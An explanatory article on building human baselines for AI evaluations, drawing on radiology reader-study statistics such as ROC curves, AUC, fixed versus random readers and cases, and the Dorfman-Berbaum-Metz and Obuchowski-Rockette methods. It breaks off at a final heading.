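# Designing human baselines for AI evaluations with multi-reader statistics

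## What a human baseline is and how accuracy is measured

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on a set of tasks, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. Developers' claims that a model has reached "expert level" in medicine, programming or chemistry usually rest on such a baseline. To produce one, researchers recruit people, give them the tasks and score their answers. Radiology researchers have done this for decades to test whether doctors diagnose better with a new kind of scan than with the old kind. The result depends on which doctors read which patients' scans, and the statistics used to handle this problem also apply to AI evaluation.

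Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) and "experts" score 75%. To tell whether the model is better, a reader also needs to know which people took the test, how many there were, which questions they answered and under what conditions.

How a model compares with humans depends on who is in the baseline. A model could easily outperform a representative sample of adults and still score below a panel of virologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state expert participants' fields, their education or experience, and how the developers recruited them. These details matter because an expert in the wrong branch of biology may know little about the threat in question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,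 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, aims to place AI systems along the whole range of human ability, so it suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education instead of experts.

The number of people matters because a small group gives a noisy average. People are also slow and expensive to test, so evaluators often give them fewer questions than the model gets. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose this, along with any rule that scored people only on questions in their own specialty. Such a rule gives people an easier test, because a chemist, for example, is scored only on chemistry while the model is scored on every subject.

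Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. McCaslin and colleagues add time limits and incentives to the list of conditions. Tired or poorly paid participants score below their ability, which makes the model look stronger than it is and, in a safety test, more dangerous.

Many published benchmarks lack these details. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit. The original studies may still have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers cannot recover their methods from the reports.

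### From reader studies to benchmarks

In radiology, an experiment in which doctors interpret a set of images for a defined task goes by the name of a reader study. Its vocabulary translates directly:

| Reader study | Benchmark | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Test-taker | A person who judges the cases or attempts the items |
| Case | Item | One thing to judge or solve, such as a scan or a question |
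| Reference standard | Answer key | The source of the answers that count as correct |

Every score measures only agreement with the reference standard, which may itself be wrong. A biopsy can settle whether a lump was cancer. Where no such test exists, *G4 & the balanced metric family* (2024) describes a common approach, in which independent experts who are not among the readers set the answers. Disagreement among these experts limits how much any score can mean.

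According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014), good practice also keeps readers from knowing each patient's disease status or how common disease is in the set. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions to avoid giving AI systems similar hints, because a model may have seen public questions and their answers in its training data.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

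Benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, which can be very misleading for yes-or-no judgments. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006), a tutorial for radiologists, gives the example of a disease that 1% of screened patients have. A system that calls every patient healthy would be 99% accurate. The percentage also combines different kinds of error, such as missed cancers and needless biopsies, which have different consequences.

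Radiologists therefore report both sensitivity, the share of positive cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity, the share of negative cases that a reader calls negative. The blind system above has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

Even this pair mixes two things. Suppose a radiologist rates ten scans for suspicion of a tumour, from 1 (almost certainly healthy) to 10 (almost certainly a tumour). Biopsy and follow-up later show that five of the patients had a tumour.

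| Patients | Ratings |
|---|---|
| With a tumour | 9, 8, 6, 5, 3 |
| Without a tumour | 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

To turn ratings into decisions, the radiologist needs a threshold: the lowest rating that counts as a "yes". Moving it changes both numbers.

| "Yes" from a rating of | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 7 of 10 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 8 of 10 |
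| 3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7 of 10 |

Suppose two radiologists would both give exactly these ratings, so they are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The first orders a biopsy only at a rating of 8 or higher and finds 40% of the tumours. The second orders one at 3 or higher and finds all of them. Someone who saw only their sensitivities would think the second radiologist far more skilled, and someone who saw only their specificities would think the reverse. They differ only in how they weigh a missed tumour against a false alarm.

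The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve can be used to compare readers independently of the thresholds they choose. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, for every possible threshold. A strict threshold gives a point near the lower left corner, where the reader raises few false alarms and finds few tumours. A lax one gives a point near the upper right. The two imaginary radiologists have the same curve, but their thresholds put them at different points on it.

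This matters when comparing a program with a radiologist. Suppose a program reaches 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the ten scans, while the aggressive radiologist reaches 100% and 40%. The program gets more scans right, but its point lies on the radiologist's curve, so the radiologist could match it by raising the threshold to 5. Metz describes the same problem for two imaging systems. When one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, a single pair of numbers for each is not enough to determine which is more accurate. A reader who answers only yes or no provides only one point on the curve.

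### The area under the curve

The usual summary of a ROC curve is the area under it, the AUC. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and 1.0 means a perfect ranking.

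That makes it possible to compute the AUC by counting pairs. Take each patient with a tumour, compare the rating with that of each patient without one, and score 1 if the tumour patient's rating is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if it is lower. The ten scans give 5 × 5 = 25 pairs:

- The scans rated 9 and 8 beat all five healthy scans: 5 points each.
- The scans rated 6 and 5 beat every healthy scan except the one rated 7: 4 points each.
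- The scan rated 3 beats the healthy scans rated 2 and 1 and ties with the one rated 3: 2½ points.

The total is 20½, and dividing it by 25 gives 0.82. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so both radiologists have an AUC of 0.82.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no clinic would use. Metz warns that if two curves cross, the one with the larger area can be lower in the range that matters to doctors. An ordinary multiple-choice question has no threshold to vary, so the percentage of correct answers remains the natural measure there. The distinction between skill and threshold matters again when a benchmark asks for a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a piece of code contains a security flaw.

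### How much of a gap is chance

Back to the model with 80% and the experts with 75%. A different set of questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error expresses how much a score would typically move from one such set to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is then

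√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for the model and 4.3 for the experts, if we treat the experts' 75% for now as the score of one typical test-taker. To get the standard error of the gap, we square the two figures, add them and take the square root, which gives 5.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured value. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. For the 5-point gap, the interval runs from about −7 to +17 points, so the data are compatible with a model that is clearly worse than the experts and with one that is far better. With 1,000 questions and the same two scores, the interval runs from 1 to 9 points, so the model's lead over this test-taker is probably real.

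The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference. Here it is about 0.40 for 100 questions and below 0.01 for 1,000. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A large p-value does not show that two scores are equal, because a study with too few readers or cases can miss a real difference. Metz stresses this point and recommends confidence intervals for that reason. An interval from −7 to +17 shows how uncertain the size and direction of the gap still are.

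If the model and the person answered the same questions, the analyst can easily make the comparison more precise by comparing their scores question by question, which partly cancels out the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores would cut the standard error of the gap from 5.9 points to 4.2, though 100 questions would still not be enough here.

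An AUC also has a standard error. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.14 for the ten scans above, so an AUC of 0.82 is barely distinguishable from guessing. In their worked example, in which one reader rated 109 CT scans, the standard error is 0.03.

### These five people, or people like them

So far only the questions have varied, but the human score of 75% also depends on who answered them. Suppose five experts answered the 100 questions and scored 60, 70, 75, 82 and 88%. The model scored higher than their average of 75% on this test, but lower than two of the five experts.

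It is less clear whether the model would beat experts of this kind in general. The spread among the five experts gives their average a standard error of 4.8 points. With so few experts, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78, so the interval runs from about 62% to 88%. The model's 80% is well inside it. Adding questions would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes from having only five experts.

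Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusions cover only the readers or cases in the study, and random if the conclusions extend to the population from which these came. Metz offers a simple way to choose. A p-value refers to imagined repetitions of the experiment, so one should ask what would change in a repetition. Would the next laboratory use the same readers? The same cases? Each combination of answers supports a different claim:

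| People | Questions | "The model is better than ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | these five experts on these 100 questions |
| Fixed | Random | these five experts on questions like these |
| Random | Fixed | experts like these on these 100 questions |
| Random | Random | experts like these on questions like these |

The uncertainty is smallest in the first row and largest in the last. Most public claims about AI and experts take the form of the last row, but the evidence often supports only the first or second. Metz argues that most radiology studies should treat both readers and cases as random, because other laboratories will have different ones. Statistical analysis that does this is called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis.

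AI evaluators have begun to distinguish between fixed and random cases when they score models. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A human baseline also requires deciding whether to treat the people as fixed or random.

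Treating a factor as random in the analysis does not make the sample representative. If all five experts work in the same research group, the interval applies only to people like them, however the report describes them. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, ask authors to state which population their conclusions cover and why, and complain that papers too often omit this.

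Researchers who sample both people and questions must also decide who answers which questions. In a fully crossed design, every reader judges every case. In a split-plot design, the readers are divided into groups, and each group judges a different block of cases. With ten experts and 200 questions, a fully crossed design requires 2,000 answers. A split-plot design with two groups of five experts, each assigned a different 100 questions, requires 1,000.

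## How far experts differ: 108 radiologists and 79 mammograms

The number of experts a baseline needs depends on how much experts differ. Beam, Layde and Sullivan measured this in 1996 for radiologists who screen women for breast cancer. They randomly selected 50 US centres with mammography units accredited by the American College of Radiology. At these centres, 108 radiologists read the same 79 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) without knowing which women had cancer. The researchers knew this from biopsies or two years of follow-up.

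They also chose the mammograms at random from women screened at one large centre, but they first sorted the women by disease status because cancer is rare in screening. In *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) calculated that a radiologist in Sweden finds about three cancers per 1,000 mammograms. At that rate, a plain random sample of 79 mammograms would most likely include no cancer.

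The radiologists' sensitivity ranged over at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women they would have sent for a biopsy ranged over at least 45. These minimums are lower 95% confidence bounds, which Beam and colleagues calculated by bootstrapping, a method that redraws many random samples from a study's own data to see how much a result moves. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, varied less, by as much as 11%.

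### Threshold and skill

The contrast suggests that radiologists differ a lot in how much suspicion they need before they recommend a biopsy. In a simple model, this difference alone can greatly change the share of cancers they find. Suppose the suspicion ratings of sick and healthy women follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.85. A radiologist who sends 10% of healthy women for a biopsy then finds 57% of the cancers, while an equally skilled colleague who sends 55% finds 94%.

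Radiologists differ considerably in accuracy. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so a difference of 0.11 covers more than a fifth of that range. In the same model, if two radiologists with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.91 both send 10% of healthy women for a biopsy, the weaker one finds 46% of the cancers and the stronger one finds 73%.

Studies of everyday screening also point to both explanations. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports sensitivities from 51.5% to 75.0% among eight Dutch radiologists. Those who referred more women for further tests tended to have higher sensitivity (correlation 0.75), which suggests that their thresholds differed. But Gommers and colleagues found some readers in Sweden, England and Norway who detected more cancers than average while flagging fewer women, and others who did the reverse. Different thresholds alone can't explain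 that. The medical news site MDedge describes a similar result for 123 American radiologists, whose sensitivity varied even when their false-positive rates were similar.

### The same radiologist, five months later

Experts also disagree with their own earlier readings. Elmore and colleagues (1994) had ten radiologists read 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women with cancer, and read them again five months later. Nobody told the radiologists they would see the same films again, and seven of the ten did not notice the repetition.

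Howard's (1994) medical thesis on the experiment, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*, reports individual results. In the first round, the most sensitive radiologist called 23 of the 27 cancers suspicious (85%) and the least sensitive called 10 (37%). Part of this gap comes from what counts as a "yes". If it is a recommendation for any immediate further tests, instead of the label "suspicious for cancer", the least sensitive radiologist's sensitivity on the same films doubles to 74%, while specificity falls from 97% to 89%. Anyone who scores human answers for a benchmark makes a similar choice about what to count.

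Howard compared readings using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.47 between two different radiologists and 0.57 between a radiologist's own two readings, so the radiologists were only somewhat more consistent with themselves than with each other. The median radiologist changed their answer on whether to recommend a biopsy in 9% of cases. These within-reader figures come from the 50 films that carried the same patient information both times.

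The other 100 films gained or lost a note on the patient's medical history between the rounds, which makes the full scores harder to compare. The ranking still changed, with the leader falling from 85% to 74% and a colleague rising from 74% to 85% to take first place. The radiologist in last place stayed there. If everyone in a study judges each case only once, we can't tell whether two people disagree because they hold different views or because one of them would answer differently on another day.

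Afterwards, eight of the radiologists met to discuss the films they had disagreed on most. Some had missed a finding. One, who had called a film normal, was "fairly shocked" to see what was on it. Others had seen the same specks of calcium but disagreed about whether their shape was suspicious. Still others had agreed on the description but disagreed about how much to worry, and only this last kind of disagreement concerns the threshold.

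The experiment probably makes radiologists look more inconsistent than they are in practice. *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation* (Kopans, 1994) objected that its design had amplified the disagreement, and Howard acknowledges that the set contained unusually many difficult cases. Disagreement also looks larger when counted by patient than by pair of readers. For 25% of the patients, at least one of the ten radiologists recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up. But ten readers make 45 pairs, and a given pair disagreed this badly in only about 3% of comparisons.

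### How much of the range is chance

A range is a poor measure of how much experts differ, because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, which are partly due to luck. It tends to grow as a study adds readers, and it is wider when each reader sees few positive cases.

In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 28 Spanish radiologists the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Sensitivity ran from 63% to 97%, a range of 34 points. If every radiologist had an 80% chance of spotting any given cancer, each score would have a standard error of 7.3 points, and the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 29 points. Most of the observed range could therefore be luck. The true share is probably smaller, because the radiologists all read the same films, and an easy or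 hard set would have moved their scores together. Specificity ran from 34% to 85%, a range of 51 points, which luck cannot explain. With 170 healthy women, the same calculation gives a range of only about 15 points.

Small numbers are an even bigger problem in data from daily practice. Barlow and colleagues (2004) linked 469,512 American screening mammograms, read by 124 radiologists, to later cancer diagnoses, but the women had only 2,402 cancers, or about 19 per radiologist. If all 124 radiologists had a true sensitivity of 80% and saw 19 cancers each, chance alone would typically produce scores from about 53% to 100%. *Addressing the challenge of assessing physician-level screening performance* found that a single year of data was enough to judge American doctors' recall rates but not their cancer detection rates. Detection takes longer to measure because only the few women with cancer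 add to the evidence on it, while every woman screened adds to the evidence on recall.

Much of the variation is still real, as the largest of these datasets on individual readers shows. *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort* (Salim, Dembrower and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.19 million mammograms from Stockholm. It ranked the 24 busiest radiologists by sensitivity and split them into quarters. Average sensitivity was 63% in the lowest quarter and 84% in the highest, a gap of 21 points. The trade outlet AuntMinnie gives the number of cancers in the whole dataset as 4,723, so each busy radiologist would have seen roughly 160. With that many cancers per reader, luck alone would separate the top and bottom quarters by only about 8 or 9 points.

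Radiologists in practice also see different patients. Two equally good radiologists might each find 90% of the cancers in fatty breasts and 60% of those in dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see. If 80% of the first radiologist's cancer patients have fatty breasts and only 20% of the second's do, they will find 84% and 66% of cancers overall. Comparing them within each type of breast removes this 18-point gap. Barlow and colleagues made adjustments of this kind. Beam and colleagues did not need to, since all their radiologists read the same films. If each expert in an AI evaluation answers different questions, their scores can likewise differ because of the questions they were given, even when they are equally skilled.

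### One expert, three or ten

To see how this variation affects a claim that a model beats humans, imagine a profession of just ten experts, who would get 58, 64, 67, 70, 73, 77, 80, 83, 86 and 92% of answers right on an endless test. Their average is 75%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. A model that also gets 75% matches the average expert, so a fair comparison should end in a draw.

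If the developers test one of the ten experts at random, the model has a 50% chance of scoring higher than that expert and a 40% chance of scoring at least 5 points higher. If they instead average three experts picked at random, the model still has a 50% chance of scoring higher (60 of the 120 possible groups), but only a 17.5% chance of scoring at least 5 points higher (21 of 120).

| Experts in the baseline | Model ahead | Ahead by 5 points or more | Ahead by 10 points or more |
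|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Three | 50% | 18% | 3% |
| All ten | Never (a tie) | Never | Never |

An average model comes out ahead half the time whether it is compared with one expert or three, but a large lead is much rarer with three. A model that is worse than average can also win, since one with a true score of 70% would beat three of the ten experts and one in six of the possible groups of three.

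The last row shows a tie only because the ten make up the whole profession. If they were a random sample from a large profession with the same spread, their average would have a standard error of about 3 points, and a model that matched the profession's average would lead them by 5 points or more in about 6% of such studies. A real test also has a limited number of questions, which adds more noise. MRMC analysis accounts for both sources.

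### Who gets into the baseline

Testing more experts helps only if they come from the right population. Suppose the developers in the example know only the five best of the ten. These five average 83.6%, so testing all of them gives a more precise estimate of how the best experts perform, not of how all ten do, and the average model looks far below human level. Random sampling prevents this because it gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. Beam and colleagues could generalize to radiologists at accredited American centres because they had sampled the centres at random.

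Elmore's group recruited in a more ordinary way. According to Howard, the group approached 15 radiologists its members knew professionally, and nine agreed. It found the tenth with a random call from the telephone directory. The group sought varied experience, and the ten radiologists had practiced for between 5 and 30 years. This probably made them more typical, but nobody can calculate how typical they were.

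The choice of population can change a baseline substantially. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* describes an experiment at the University of Chicago in which 75 general radiologists found on average 70% of 50 visible cancers, with individual scores from 8% to 98%. Three specialists in mammography averaged 81%. A program that found 75% would have scored higher than the average generalist but lower than the average specialist. The generalist who found 98% also raised many false alarms.

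Recruiting by credentials is not a reliable substitute for sampling. Barlow and colleagues found that radiologists who read more mammograms a year had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, while those with more years of experience had lower sensitivity and higher specificity. Once the analysis allowed for thresholds, neither volume nor years of experience was detectably associated with accuracy. In a study of 24 community radiologists, summarised in the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, younger, more recently trained doctors likewise had two to four times as many false positives as older ones. A baseline of recent graduates could therefore differ from one of veterans mainly in how readily its members answer "yes".

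Human baselines for AI rarely use random samples of experts. Developers tend to recruit through contractors, online platforms and their own contacts, partly because random sampling requires a list to draw from. The American College of Radiology has a list of accredited centres, but no one keeps a register of competent programmers or of people who can solve hard chemistry problems. Researchers without such a list can still report how many people they approached and how many declined. They can also publish each participant's score to show how much the result depends on one or two people.

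## Testing a machine against a panel: nine radiologists and a detection program

A baseline's uncertainty comes partly from which readers are on the panel and partly from which cases are sampled, and the two sources are hard to separate. When nine readers judge the same 200 cases, a difficult set lowers all their scores together, so their 1,800 answers are not independent.

In 1992 Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (the Metz of the ROC tutorial) published what became the most popular way to handle this. Their problem was that an AUC belongs to a whole set of cases, while ordinary statistics needs one number per case. They calculated the AUC with all *c* cases and again without case *k*, and combined the two into a "pseudovalue":

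*c* × (AUC with all cases) − (*c* − 1) × (AUC without case *k*).

This represents case *k*'s contribution to the reader's score. Analysis of variance, a standard way to divide variation among its sources, can then separate differences between readers from differences between cases.

Obuchowski and Rockette proposed an alternative in 1995 that analyses each reader's AUC directly and allows the errors of different readers to be correlated, since the readers see the same cases. The method works with any measure of accuracy and has a firmer theoretical basis.

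Both methods originally found significant differences too rarely. If two kinds of scan are equally good, a test at the 0.05 level should find a "significant" difference in 5% of studies. Hillis, Berbaum and Metz (2008) simulated such studies in *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis*, and the 1992 method found a difference in only 3.6% of them with one common way of estimating the AUC. The 1995 method could be much further off. The imaging researcher Dev Chakraborty recalls in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* that it found no significant differences in 2,000 simulated studies, when it should have found about 100. Stephen Hillis, a statistician at the University of Iowa, suggested a different formula for the degrees of freedom, which set the multiplier for the confidence interval, and the rate rose to 5%.

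Hillis and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods*, also showed that the two test statistics have the same form. The corrected methods give the same answer when they use the same estimates. Researchers still use them to test AI. For example, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* applied the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method to cardiologists working with and without an AI assistant.

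### One program, nine radiologists

These methods compare two kinds of scan, or two ways of working, by having the same doctors try both. A comparison of doctors with a machine has only one set of images, several doctors and one program.

Studies that compared a detection program directly with radiologists used to be rare in breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious regions on a mammogram, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them as second readers, meaning that the radiologist looks first and then sees the program's marks. Researchers therefore mostly tested radiologists with and without the program. In *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists*, Chakraborty objects that this test is too easy on the program, which isn't penalized for missing a cancer that the radiologist finds or for raising a false alarm that the radiologist ignores.

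He knew of only one breast screening study that tested a program alone, *Standalone computer-aided detection compared to radiologists' performance* (Hupse and colleagues, 2013). Nine certified screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms without the program's help. Eighty mammograms showed a single malignant mass and 120 showed no cancer. The readers rated how suspicious each mammogram was from 0 to 100 and marked the most suspicious spot.

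Chakraborty reanalysed a similar dataset from the same group, with nine radiologists. Their average AUC was 0.849 and the program's was 0.817, a difference of 0.032.

Hupse and colleagues compared the radiologists with the program using a t-test, which checks whether the average of several scores differs from a given value by more than their spread would explain. Chakraborty applied this test to the AUCs and got a p-value of 0.012, so the radiologists appeared to be better. But the test treats the program's score as a known constant, although a different set of 200 mammograms would have changed both the program's score and the radiologists' scores.

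### Building the model

Chakraborty solves this by treating the program as one more reader and subtracting its score from everyone else's. Let θ₀ be the program's AUC and θⱼ the AUC of radiologist *j* on the same mammograms. Each radiologist then has a gap

ψⱼ = θⱼ − θ₀,

which the model splits into three parts:

ψⱼ = Δ + Rⱼ + εⱼ.

- Δ is the mean gap in the whole population of such radiologists and mammograms. This is what the study is trying to estimate.
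- Rⱼ is the reader effect: how far this radiologist's own long-run gap lies from the mean.
- εⱼ is the error that comes from using these 200 mammograms instead of others. It also includes the radiologist's inconsistency from one reading to the next.

The radiologists' errors are related because they all read the same mammograms and the same θ₀ is subtracted from every score. *Var* is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of one radiologist's error. *Cov2* is the covariance between two radiologists' errors, which measures how strongly they move together. The "2" comes from the version of the method for two kinds of scan, which needs three covariances.

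With *J* radiologists, averaging the gaps divides the reader effects and the individual part of the error by *J*, but leaves the shared part untouched. If σ² is the true variance of the reader effects, the squared standard error of the mean gap is

σ²/*J* + (*Var* − *Cov2*)/*J* + *Cov2*.

We cannot observe σ² directly. What we see is *S*², the variance of the *J* measured gaps, which on average equals σ² + *Var* − *Cov2*. The shared part of the error is missing from it because it moves all the gaps up or down by the same amount and so does not spread them apart. Substituting *S*² simplifies the formula to

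squared standard error = *S*²/*J* + *Cov2*.

### Estimating Cov2 with the jackknife

*Cov2* describes how the gaps would vary together from one set of cases to another, but the study has only one set. The jackknife estimates *Cov2* from that set by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every gap from the rest.

Suppose Anna, Ben and a machine answer five questions. For each person and question, the difference is 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the machine was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong.

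| Question | Anna minus machine | Ben minus machine | Anna's gap without it | Ben's gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each person's gap over all five questions is 0.2, and so is the average of their five leave-one-out gaps. To get Anna's variance, we subtract 0.2 from each of her leave-one-out gaps, square the differences, add them up and multiply by (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of questions. That gives 0.175 × 4/5 = 0.14, and Ben's variance is the same. For the covariance, we multiply Anna's difference by Ben's for each left-out question instead of squaring, which gives 0.1125 × 4/5 = 0.09.

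Most of the covariance comes from questions 1 and 5. The machine failed one that both people got right and solved the other, which both got wrong, so dropping either question moves both gaps in the same direction.

The jackknife multiplies the sum of squared distances by (*K* − 1)/*K*, whereas an ordinary variance divides the sum by *K* − 1. It uses the larger factor because removing one case changes the sample far less than drawing a new sample would, which makes the distances too small.

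With nine radiologists and 200 mammograms, the calculation produces nine variances, whose average is *Var*, and 36 covariances, whose average is *Cov2*. Chakraborty obtained 0.00140 for *Var* and 0.000924 for *Cov2*, so the errors of two radiologists had a correlation of about 0.66.

### Opposite verdicts from the same data

The nine AUC gaps have a variance *S*² of 0.000878, so the calculation is:

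- Readers: 0.000878 / 9 = 0.000098
- Cases: *Cov2* = 0.000924
- Sum: 0.001022, with a square root of 0.032

The standard error is as large as the gap. The 95% interval runs from −0.031 to 0.095 and the p-value is 0.32, so the data are compatible with a program slightly better than the average radiologist and with one much worse.

The t-test leaves out *Cov2*, so its standard error is the square root of 0.000098, or 0.0099, less than a third of the standard error with *Cov2* included. The interval runs from 0.009 to 0.055, which makes the same gap significant.

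Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. If we treat the cases as fixed, we can conclude that radiologists like these probably outperform the program on these 200 mammograms. Treating both readers and cases as random tests whether such radiologists would outperform it on mammograms of this kind, and this study is too small to answer that.

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say*, Hupse and colleagues found that the program did better than the radiologists on mammograms of cancers that the original screening had missed and of healthy women whom it had referred for more tests. They concluded that the gap between the program and the radiologists depended heavily on the dataset. A statistical test that treats the cases as fixed cannot account for this. Even a test that treats them as random covers only datasets with a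 similar mix of cases, and the group warned that theirs was very different from everyday screening.

More radiologists would barely reduce the standard error, because they would shrink *S*²/*J*, which is already small, but not *Cov2*. With an unlimited number of radiologists, it would still be the square root of 0.000924, or 0.030, compared with 0.032 for nine. With nine radiologists and four times as many mammograms, it would be about 0.017.

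Much of *Cov2* comes from the program. The program's AUC of 0.817 has a 95% interval from 0.752 to 0.882, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.0011. The luck that the radiologists share adds about 0.00035. We then subtract about 0.0005, because mammograms that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for the program. Averaging nine radiologists partly cancels out their individual quirks, but there is only one program, so its luck with the cases affects every gap.

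Hillis's correction also matters here. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used *J* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 8 for nine radiologists and gives a multiplier of 2.31. The corrected number is

(*J* − 1) × [(*S*² + *J* × *Cov2*) / *S*²]²,

or about 878, with a multiplier of 1.96. The larger multiplier is a penalty for estimating a variance from only nine people. But in this study, over 90% of the squared standard error comes from the cases, so the full penalty would be excessive.

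Kooi and colleagues (2016) reached the same test indirectly. They compared four radiologists with a program on 398 image regions, using software that expected each reader to judge every case in two ways. So they entered the program's ratings four times, as if four identical readers had produced them. According to *Standalone CAD*, a newer version of Chakraborty's account, their colleague Karssemeijer asked several ROC experts whether this was valid, and they thought it probably was. Chakraborty confirmed this by showing that, on the Hupse data, the method gives the same p-values as his own model. It also gives a reader variance of zero, which he calls an artefact. In the two-way model, this variance reflects how far readers who do well one way also do well the other way, and four identical copies of a program cannot show this pattern.

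### When the location counts

The AUC uses only the suspicion ratings, so a program gets full credit for rating a cancer patient's mammogram as highly suspicious even if it did so because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. Hupse and colleagues therefore counted a cancer as found only if the reader had also marked the right place. They measured the share of cancers found at thresholds where 5% or 20% of the healthy women would get a false alarm. Chakraborty added the share found with no limit on false alarms.

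| Measure | Radiologists | Program | p-value, cases fixed | p-value, both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| Cancers located, 5% false alarms | 49% | 45% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Cancers located, 20% false alarms | 71% | 59% | 0.0002 | 0.042 |
| Cancers located, no limit | 78% | 68% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |

At a 20% false-alarm rate, all nine radiologists found more cancers than the program, with individual detection rates from 65% to 81%. This is much weaker evidence than nine independent comparisons would be, because every radiologist was compared with the same program on the same mammograms. The p-value is tiny when cases are treated as fixed, but it rises to 0.042 when both radiologists and cases are treated as random, and the interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 23 percentage points.

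The result seems to be significant because location data widened the gap between the program and the radiologists, though Chakraborty attributes it to location data making the measurement less noisy. With no limit on false alarms, the standard error is larger than for the AUC (0.053 against 0.032), but the gap is more than three times as large. The program was apparently quite good at detecting that something was wrong with a mammogram and less good at locating it.

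The evidence for the radiologists' lead is still weak. Hupse and colleagues tested two thresholds, and a common correction for running two tests requires a p-value below 0.025 instead of 0.05, so 0.042 would not be significant. With Obuchowski and Rockette's original degrees of freedom, the p-value would be about 0.08. A researcher who chose among the four measures after seeing the table could report either verdict, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the data.

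### Resampling only the cases

The opposite error is to let the cases vary while treating the readers as fixed. This happens, for example, when an analyst averages the panel's answers and then bootstraps the cases. The squared standard error is then

(*Var* + (*J* − 1) × *Cov2*) / *J*,

which leaves out the true differences between readers, σ²/*J*.

For the nine radiologists, this lowers the standard error of the AUC gap only from 0.032 to 0.031, because their true gaps differed little. More than half of the variance in their measured gaps was the kind of error that *Var* and *Cov2* describe, and the rest corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

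Treating readers as fixed rather than random can matter a great deal in other studies. In a planning example by Hillis and Schartz with five readers and two types of MRI scan, the study needs 213 cases if the readers are random but only 126 if they are fixed. Wrongly treating readers as fixed is most serious when experts vary widely and there are many cases, as is often true of AI benchmarks.

### The same model for a benchmark

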